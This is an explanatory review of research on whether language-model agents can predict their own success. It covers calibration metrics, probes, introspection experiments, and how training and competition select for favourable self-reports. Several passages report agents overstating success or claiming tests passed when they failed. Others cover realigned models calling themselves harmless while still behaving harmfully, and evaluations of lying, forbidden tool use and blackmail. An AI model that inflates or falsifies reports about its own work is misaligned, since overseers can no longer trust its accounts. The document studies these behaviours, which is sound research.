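# Whether AI agents know what they can and cannot do, and how training and competition shape what they report

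## What it means for an agent to know its own abilities

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps. The model writes an action, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action. These agents repair software, look things up and handle customer requests. People who give work to an agent usually also want to know whether it can do the job, how the job is going and, at the end, whether it succeeded. The agent can answer these questions fluently, but its answers are often too favourable. It is a separate question whether they reflect any knowledge of its own abilities.

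Developers train the underlying model in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of writing, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the correct one more likely. The model learns a good deal about computers, people and AI systems, but little about itself, since most of the text is older than the model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from an automated test, a human rater, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers as people would. What the agent writes about its own work is part of that behaviour, so the score can shape that too. The weights usually stay fixed after training. When someone asks a working agent about its chances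 of success, it can draw on its weights and the record of the task so far.

### Before, during and after a task

An agent can assess itself before, during or after a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who wants a login service repaired. Before any code exists, an agent estimates a 72% chance of success. Another agent, monitoring the work partway through, estimates 78%. An agent reviewing the finished repair estimates 92%, and another reviewer, told to look for faults, still estimates 85%. The repair fails. Kaddour and colleagues found such overestimates in all three models they tested.

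In their experiments the agent that does the work and the agents that judge it run on the same underlying model. What they ask for is

P(an agent running on model M succeeds at task t, given information I)

and the information I changes from one moment to the next. Before the task, the agent may read the code but may not run or change anything, since otherwise it could simply try the repair and see. During the task it sees the steps so far, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way. Afterwards it sees the proposed repair. The reviewer is the "author" of that repair only in the sense that it shares weights with the agent that wrote it.

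Other researchers define the terms differently. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, "before" means that the model has seen only the task description and none of the files. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent doing the task attaches a number from 0 to 100 to every action, giving the chance that the whole task eventually succeeds, given everything up to that point. The number rates the whole task rather than the current step because a long task allows many valid routes, and there is often no fact about whether one step was the correct one. The way the number is collected may matter less than one would fear. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared three ways of collecting it from one model on web-search tasks (alongside each action, in a tag after the reasoning, and through a separate question after each step),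 and its predictive value followed the same pattern over the task with all three.

### Three senses of "self-awareness"

Researchers use the term "self-awareness" loosely. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for instance, includes a model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it has the knowledge to answer a question. A model can give a good answer to "can you do this?" for quite different reasons.

An agent's reports about its own abilities may be accurate even if it hasn't inspected its own workings. Suppose an agent answers "probably not" whenever a task would take a person a week, and it does fail those tasks. Its reports are right, but a rule based only on task length could have produced them. Lindsey (2026) gives a purer example in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*: a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard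 design) only because it learned the phrase in training.

Self-specific knowledge is knowledge of what sets one model apart, beyond what is true of AI systems or tasks in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for it by asking a model how often it would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, and then asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the answer about itself predicts the model's measured behaviour no better than the generic answer does, the model has shown only a general theory of AI agents. If it does have self-specific knowledge, its answers should also fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of other models.

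A test like this needs strengths and weaknesses that are specific to the individual model, and these may be surprisingly small. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in how models perform across subjects belonged to the individual model, because models largely struggle with the same subjects. A model could therefore predict its exam results by subject rather well with almost no knowledge specific to itself. On tests of whether agents keep to a policy, the model-specific share reached about 97%. Long tasks with tools may also leave more room for differences between models, but one cannot assume that they do.

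Researchers also disagree about where self-specific knowledge comes from. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which a person can know about without watching their own behaviour, in a way that isn't available to an onlooker. Philosophers call this privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They test this definition on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model can guess its own temperature from how odd its text looks, but an outsider with the same text can do that too. An agent can know its own abilities without privileged access. For example, a model that has read its own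 test results knows something specific to itself, even though anyone else could learn it from the same results.

Here, explicit self-awareness means that an agent has a representation of its own abilities and uses it to decide and to report. *Blind Spots* lists examples of these decisions: how many turns to take, how much effort to put into reasoning, and when to pass the task to a stronger model. An agent that states a 20% chance of success but acts exactly as it would at 90% may have such a representation, but it isn't using it to decide.

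Lindsey's criteria for introspective awareness are stricter in some ways than the definition of explicit self-awareness of ability. A model's report shows introspective awareness if it is accurate, if it would change when the internal state changed, if that influence runs inside the model rather than through text the model has already written, and if the model registered the state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the part of a model that produces the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. If the model answers "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation produced the last word, it fails the last condition, since it did not recognize the state before saying the word. Lindsey concedes that his own experiments give only indirect evidence on this condition. Explicit self-awareness of ability does not require the influence to stay inside the model,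 so an agent meets the definition if it reads in a log that it has failed at three database migrations and hands the fourth to someone else. But the agent must act on what it represents, which Lindsey's criteria do not require.

None of this concerns consciousness. A phone stores its battery level, displays it and dims the screen when the level is low. It represents its own state and uses that representation, but nobody concludes that it feels anything. Lindsey also sets aside the question of subjective experience.

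### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are easily confused properties of an agent's stated probabilities. An agent is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. An agent discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it succeeds at than to the tasks it fails, even if its probabilities are too high or too low overall.

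The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failed task, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The simplest measure of calibration is overconfidence, which is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure. Expected calibration error (ECE) is finer-grained. It is computed by grouping predictions with similar stated probabilities, taking the absolute difference between each group's average prediction and its success rate, and averaging these differences weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and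 always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true belief earns the best expected score, which makes it a candidate for a training reward.

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, solve the same 4 of 10 tasks. Agent A estimates its chance of success at 0.8 on each task it solves and 0.7 on each task it fails. Agent B estimates 0.4 on every task. The last column shows Agent A's estimates with 0.34 subtracted from each.

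| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A, lowered by 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated probability | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE | 0.50 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, and its numbers are no help at all in deciding which of the ten results to check. Agent A is overconfident on average, yet anyone who learns to read 0.8 as "yes" and 0.7 as "no" can predict every outcome. The Brier score nonetheless ranks B ahead of A. Lowering all of A's estimates repairs the average and improves the Brier score while adding no information about which tasks will fail. The ECE stays high because A now states 0.46 for tasks that it always solves. (ECE also depends on the grouping. Put all ten of A's original estimates in one group and it drops from 0.50 to 0.34.)

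Capability self-knowledge is mostly a matter of discrimination, which means telling the tasks an agent will succeed at from the tasks it will fail. An agent's average confidence, whether inflated or modest, does not show whether it has this ability.

Kaddour and colleagues saw this difference in practice. When they told a reviewing agent on GPT-5.2-Codex to hunt for bugs, its ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but its AUROC barely moved (0.58 before, 0.55 after). Its estimates had dropped by nearly the same amount on repairs that worked (0.11) as on repairs that didn't (0.12). Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from old estimates to actual outcomes, brought the ECE down to 0.01 without any bug-hunting. Because the agent's discrimination was so weak, the rescaled estimates probably sat close to the overall success rate, much like Agent B's. In the other two models, estimates dropped more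 on failed repairs than on successful ones, as they would if bug-hunting had helped the agents tell the two apart, but with 100 tasks the difference could have been chance. With samples of that size, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC before starting work ran from 0.50 to 0.75.

Even an AUROC near 1 would not show that an agent has knowledge specific to itself. If some tasks are plainly harder than others, any competent observer can rank them, and the agent may be doing the same without using any knowledge of its own abilities.

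### Selection, and where it acts on agents

Agent A's numbers are consistently too high, even though it can tell its successes from its failures. One possible explanation is that some process has favoured high numbers in themselves. Such a process is called selection. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) set out three requirements for it in evolution. Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences to some degree. In general terms, selection requires variation, differential retention and transmission.

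Lewontin stressed that this requires few assumptions. Inheritance can work by any mechanism, including cultural transmission, and the variants don't have to compete for scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

Animal and plant breeders use an equation for the speed of the process:

response = heritability × selection differential

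The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. Heritability, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap that reappears in the offspring. The response is the change in the population's average after one generation. Suppose a company has fifty versions of an agent that state, on average, a 60% chance of success. It keeps the ten that test users like best, and these average 70%, so the selection differential is 10 points. If heritability is 0.5, the next set of versions will average 65%, and three more rounds with the same differential and heritability would bring the average to 80%. If heritability is zero, the average will not change, however strict the selection. Claims will also tend to rise if users ignore stated probabilities but prefer fluent agents, and fluent agents happen to claim more, although the one-trait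 equation then predicts the size of the rise less well. Nobody has established that these quantities hold steady for AI agents, so the equation is more useful for identifying the conditions under which selection would change claims than for forecasting the change.

Selection acts on agents in at least four places.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at the same task, the attempts differ partly by chance, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Dennett (1974) called the law of effect, by which animals repeat what has been rewarded, closely analogous to natural selection, with a "population" of responses in place of a population of organisms. Donahoe (2012), in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Evolutionary Biology*, draws the same parallel. It does not fit all learning. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*,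 distinguishes trial-and-error learning from learning correlations, as Pavlov's dogs did when they came to expect food at the sound of a bell. By this distinction, learning to predict text seems more like what the dogs did, and selection on the agent's own behaviour begins with reinforcement learning.

Developers also train several versions of a model, compare them on tests and with users, release one, and often start the next round of training from it. Because the weights are copied, the next round begins with nearly all of the released version's traits, including habits nobody examined.

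Automated search changes an agent's instructions, tools or code rather than the model itself. A program generates variants, scores them, keeps the best ones and modifies those again. Livestock breeders do much the same when they rank their animals by milk yield and breed from the top group.

The last is users' choice of product. Rival agents differ, and customers stay or leave. Traits are passed on least reliably here, because revenue pays for a successor that may not resemble the product people liked, and competitors copy the features they can see.

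These processes can push in different directions. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles outgrow the normal ones inside the cell, but any fungus with only abnormal particles dies. Likewise, a style of report that earns high scores in training could drive away customers who check the work, or the reverse. *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993) describes selection as a filter that will retain a suitable variant if one arises, though nothing guarantees that one will. Selection could therefore favor accurate self-assessment only if it sometimes appeared and was rewarded when it did.

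### Reasons that no one represents

A behaviour can exist because of its effects even if the agent performing it has no idea of them. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes at length Dennett's best-known example, a ground-nesting bird that feigns a broken wing when a predator comes near and so draws it away from the chicks. One could justify the trick by reasoning that the predator will find the nest unless something distracts it, and that it will chase a bird it thinks it can catch. The bird almost certainly has no such thoughts, though it may feel an urge. The display exists because it fools predators, which is a reason that neither the bird nor anyone else ever had in mind. Dennett calls this a free-floating rationale. The broader idea is competence without comprehension, which *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) traces to Darwin.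 A process can produce a superb machine without involving any knowledge of how to make one.

Benzon thinks the term does harm. In his view, the rationale is an idea in the observer's head that corresponds to a real pattern among bird, chicks and predator, and there is no need to describe it as floating. That seems a fair complaint about the metaphor, but the notion is still useful because we can use the rationale to predict where the behaviour will occur. Dennett's example is a moth with eye spots on its wings that deceive birds. One would not expect the spots to evolve where the only predators are bats, which do not hunt by sight.

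The same reasoning applies to an agent that writes "all tests pass" when some did not. It might not represent the failure. It might represent the failure but not why favorable reports are rewarded. Or it might represent both, which would be deception in the full sense. Selection could produce any of the three. In each case we would expect more false reports where the scorer cannot check them than where it can, so that pattern alone would not distinguish the cases.

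Dennett's rule is not to credit a creature with comprehension if competence without it would explain what the creature does. In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, Clatterbuck (2018) examines the step from minds that merely act in accordance with reasons to minds that represent them, and points out that the rule's soundness depends on its assumptions about which kinds of minds exist and how they arise. Dennett assumes that comprehension is rare and unique to humans. This is plausible for birds, but the assumption needs separate evidence for language models, because they learn from a vast amount of writing in which people explain their reasons, including their reasons for exaggerating.

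## The view that models have partial knowledge of their own abilities

Some researchers hold that language models have some internal information about what they can and cannot do, even if their reports reflect it poorly. Most of the evidence comes from short questions with known answers, because experimenters can compare a model's estimates with its actual success on thousands of them. Researchers have studied long tasks with tools much less in this way, so part of the debate is about how well the results apply to those tasks.

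### Knowing what one knows

The standard starting point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which reports experiments on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The experiments measured two probabilities.

To measure P(True), experimenters have a model answer a question, such as who the first US president was. They then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it gives to "(A)" as its next word. Without examples to follow, the models' probabilities were near 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty worked examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than the models' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question first also helped. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more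 likely to be correct than its answers in general. Still, P(True) is mostly a judgement about the world, since whether Washington was the first president doesn't depend on who proposed the answer.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is closer to capability self-knowledge. It is the probability that the model would answer correctly, estimated from the question alone. To train the model to estimate it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864.

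The estimate carried over unevenly to other tasks. When the model was trained only on trivia, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on supplying the last word of a passage. Calibration was often poor on these tasks, usually because the estimates were too low. Discrimination on unfamiliar tasks improved with model size. P(IK) also responded to information in the model's input. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the experimenters put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question. This matters for agents because their chances of success depend heavily on what they can look up.

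P(IK) might simply measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that had learned from different text, using the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on those that only Model B could. For Model B the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. Some of the signal is specific to the model, then, but only about 6 percentage points of it show up here. (Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with "capable AI agents in general" goes after the same confound.)

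The researchers read P(IK) from an output they added to the model, not from anything the model says. They also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, hoping that this would carry over better to new tasks, but saw no major gain in early experiments. Nearly all of these results concern models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

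A more direct way to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge is to test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model given the same records. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. If the first model only learns patterns from the records, a second model of similar or greater ability should predict its behaviour about as well.

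A typical question is what the second character of the model's answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. Asking for a property of the answer prevents the model from passing by just answering the original question. The models could not write out any reasoning first. They trained on about 30,000 examples from six datasets and were tested on questions from six others.

After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on records of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Each model predicted itself 13 to 17 points better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.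 GPT-3.5, a weaker model, predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models did.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new practice at self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

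The suggested explanation is self-simulation, in which the model internally works out the start of its answer and then reads off the property. This would also explain where the method failed, since some answers are too long to simulate in one pass through the network. The models did no better than guessing the most common response when asked about the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. The advantage also disappeared on a question that matters more for honesty, which was whether the model would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%, so this level of accuracy did not require special access to Llama. The training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge.

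An agent's repair of a login service is much longer than a movie review, and it depends on files and test results that the agent hasn't seen yet. Even for short answers, a model can use simulation to predict what it would do, but success depends on whether that would be right. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could partly get around this by reporting 80% confidence when it would give the same answer in 80% of its attempts. This works when wrong answers vary between attempts, but a model that would make the same mistake every time would report high confidence in a wrong answer.

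### Signals inside the network

As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model will succeed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six models at the end of a question, before the model began to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model later answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line between the two averages. A new question's score is its position along that line.

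They compared the probe with the confidence the model stated when asked, and with an outside classifier that had learned from the model's past results but saw only the text of the question. The table gives the AUROC of each for their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probe and the outside classifier only on trivia.

| Questions | Probe | Outside classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
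| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On the factual questions, the activations contained information about whether the model would answer correctly that its stated confidence mostly left out. On trivia, the gap was even wider in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated confidence was hardly better than guessing (0.502), while the probe reached 0.804. The outside classifier beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models but did much worse on most new kinds of question, which suggests that the probe was detecting something other than the topics a model tends to get wrong. Some of the information does reach the model's answers, since the questions to which a model replied "I don't know" unprompted usually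 lay at the low end of the line. The probe did not predict success on multi-step word problems.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had more success with mathematics and code in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, where they trained probes directly on those tasks. One of their datasets included difficulty ratings based on how students had performed on the same problems. The probes used the model's activations to predict these human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate, with lower correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Their estimates of the model's success rate still predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

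The signal also weakened as the model did more work before answering. When GPT-OSS-20B went from its low to its high reasoning setting, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may have changed form rather than disappeared. But a model's state before it starts plausibly contains less information about the outcome of a long task, like those agents do, than about the outcome of a short one.

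*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also looked for the signal after a model had begun work. It applied a probe 48 tokens (words or word fragments) into the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, and got an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features predicted success about as well as the probe across different questions. Some signal remained between two answers to the same question, which is more interesting because the question's difficulty can't explain a difference between them. Only 45 of the 412 answers in the main test were wrong, so the AUROC is not very precise.

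A probe that extracts this information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In work by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a separate program, not the models, used the probes' estimates to choose which model should handle each problem. It matched the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. A related gap exists for ordinary facts. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can rank the correct answer highest internally and still systematically fail to give it.

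In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that models use this knowledge. They looked for the signals that determine whether a model answers a question or declines, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Google's small Gemma 2 models they found a feature that was active on names the model knew facts about, such as LeBron James or the song "Yellow Submarine", and another that was active on made-up ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine". When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-weight model declined almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

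The model therefore represents one of its own limits, and this representation affects what it does. The features were present before chat training, which suggests that the training made use of an existing signal. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the signal may be specific to recalling facts. An agent that recognizes every library in a codebase, for example, may still be unable to fix a bug in it.

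### Noticing a planted concept

To test whether models can report on their internal states, Lindsey injected concepts into their activations. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words. He added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model passed if it reported the injection before using the word itself and correctly identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The released models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general push toward "yes" does not explain the result.

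Another of his experiments is closer to what an agent does when it reports on its own actions. He inserted an out-of-place word, again "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the reply, the model said the word was intentional. It seems to have relied partly on its earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own.

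Several groups repeated the basic detection result in 2026 with models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found it in a Qwen and a Llama model over 821 concepts, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it in Gemma 3 27B to one group of features that respond to the disturbance and suppress a second group, which otherwise produces the answer "no". When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They interpret this to mean that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, which hid its ability to detect them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise found that the signal appeared in the middle layers and weakened in the last ones. If this interpretation is right, self-reports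 can understate what a model detects about itself.

It is less clear what the models are detecting. They often detect an injection but name the wrong concept, commonly "apples". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had passed the original test, frequently reported injections in these trials too. When given the choice between a manipulated prompt and a manipulated internal state, they failed to tell the two apart. The models may only be detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test cannot establish introspection, not that models lack it.

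A sense that something is odd could help an agent if it also responded to plans going wrong, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. A planted thought about bread is a large, artificial disturbance, whereas an agent that has misread a bug may be in an ordinary internal state.

### Describing trained-in tendencies

Models can also describe habits they picked up in training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, but never described it. The models could later describe the behaviour themselves.

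In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such descriptions stay accurate when the behaviour changes again. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which is known to make models harmful in unrelated conversations too. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage the models rated themselves on scales such as "harmless or harmful" and "honest or dishonest", without seeing examples of their own behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating of misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round of training and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

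The ratings were least reliable after the corrective training. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of this difference came from the two smaller models, which were again describing themselves as harmless while still behaving harmfully. One would expect this if training could change a model's self-description partly independently of its conduct. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to call themselves misaligned.

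In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a further reason to suspect a simple mechanism. They induced this kind of self-description with a minimal add-on to a model's weights, and reproduced nearly all of the add-on's effect by adding a single pattern to the activations. The representations were separate for different tasks, so the self-descriptions did not seem to come from a general store of self-knowledge.

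Models can also report a tendency more easily than an ability. A model that always writes insecure code can give the same true answer whenever someone asks about its code. But to know whether it can repair a particular login service, it needs a separate estimate for that repair. On coding tasks, agents' estimates separate successes from failures somewhat better than chance.

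## The view that models know AI systems in general, not themselves

Most of the text about AI that a language model learns from was written before the model existed, and describes what earlier models could do, where they failed and how an AI assistant usually talks. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on a huge number of tasks, but leaves the model no record of its results, such as that it repaired forty login services and failed to repair twenty-five others. On this view, a model asked whether it can do a task answers from a general picture of AI systems and from how hard the task looks.

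Blandfort and Pawar suggest this explanation for their own results, and add that the usual training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, warns that models can produce convincing introspective answers from what they memorized in training, so researchers need tests that don't take those answers at face value.

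If this view is right, a model's answers about itself should be no more accurate than its answers about AI systems in general, and they should describe other models about as well as they describe the model itself. A new model should also tend to underrate itself, since the systems it has read about were weaker.

### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested the first two of these predictions with nine evaluations, each of which measures how often a model does something under different conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and compares that rate across exam subjects. The others cover exam accuracy, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure,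 breaking an airline's rules as its customer-service agent, handing the airline's customers over to a human, and extreme scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or leak documents. The twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set to low.

The researchers then asked each model to predict in how many of 100 such situations "you" would behave this way. In a matching question, they asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". They also varied how much the model could see. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. A model that gives the same number every time scores 0.

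They estimated the highest correlation that the noise allowed, called the noise ceiling, because a rate measured on 20 questions is partly luck and even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. They left out cases in which the measurements were too noisy or the behaviour hardly varied, since a low score there could simply mean that there was nothing measurable to predict. They also chose their question wordings using some of the conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and scored the remaining conditions once. Nine of their thirteen expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

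| What the predictor sees | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 | not asked | 0.28 (an outside model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

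When the models were given only a description, their reports about themselves were close to useless. More information helped, but asking about "you" did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 has a 95% interval of −0.10 to +0.03, which is consistent with at most a small advantage from asking about the model itself.

The 0.35 figure is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging cancels some of each model's peculiar errors, so the average could predict a model's behaviour better than the model's own answers do, even if the model knew something about itself. Comparing individual models avoids this problem. When models could see the exact questions, a model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

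One could also object that the generic question was not fully generic, because its description of the situation still addressed the model as "you". The model might have imagined its own response and reported that as a fact about AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person for the six smaller models. When the models could see the exact questions, the version about the model itself scored 0.37 and the generic version scored 0.38.

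Reluctance to admit bad behaviour doesn't seem to explain the result either. On sensitive topics, survey researchers sometimes ask people only how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on the smaller models in four evaluations, and the rates they estimated had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour.

The row on measured rates matters for agents that keep logs. Models predicted themselves better after reading their own records, but they predicted other models about as well from those models' records (0.24 for themselves, 0.25 for others). An agent could therefore learn about itself from its log, but another reader could learn as much from the same log.

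The three frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller models did. The difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

### How much there was to know about ability

Only the exam evaluation, which Blandfort and Pawar call Capability, measures ability. Each model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, and the final test compared its predicted and actual accuracy in 23 of them. As mentioned earlier, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation belonged to the individual model. That estimate comes from the formula

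share specific to the model = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's results and the average results of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. On Capability, r was 0.83. If noise limited every predictor to 0.85, for example, the formula would give about 5%. Even this overstates what a model could know about itself, since some of its peculiarities may be impossible for it to report.

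The next table compares Capability with four of the other evaluations. It uses the predictions that models made when shown the exact questions or, for tasks that took many steps, the opening of the task.

| Evaluation | Share specific to the model | About itself | About AI agents in general | Average of other models' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy (Capability) | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
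| Wrong answers for points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Breaking an airline's rules | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

On Capability, someone who knew exactly how other models perform would predict a model's results with a score of about 0.83, and knowing exactly what sets that model apart could add almost nothing. We would therefore expect the question about "you" and the generic question to score about the same whether or not models have self-specific knowledge of their abilities, so finding no difference between them is weak evidence that models lack this knowledge.

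On Capability, the models mostly lacked general knowledge. Given only a description, they scored 0.06 at predicting their accuracy by subject. Even when shown the questions, they reached only about half the score achievable by predicting from other models' results.

Subject averages are also coarse. Two models with the same score in law may miss different questions, and an agent needs to know whether it can do a particular repair. Kadavath and colleagues found their small model-specific signal at the level of individual questions. Comparing answers to the "you" and generic questions on individual long tasks would test whether a model knows its own abilities much better than subject averages do.

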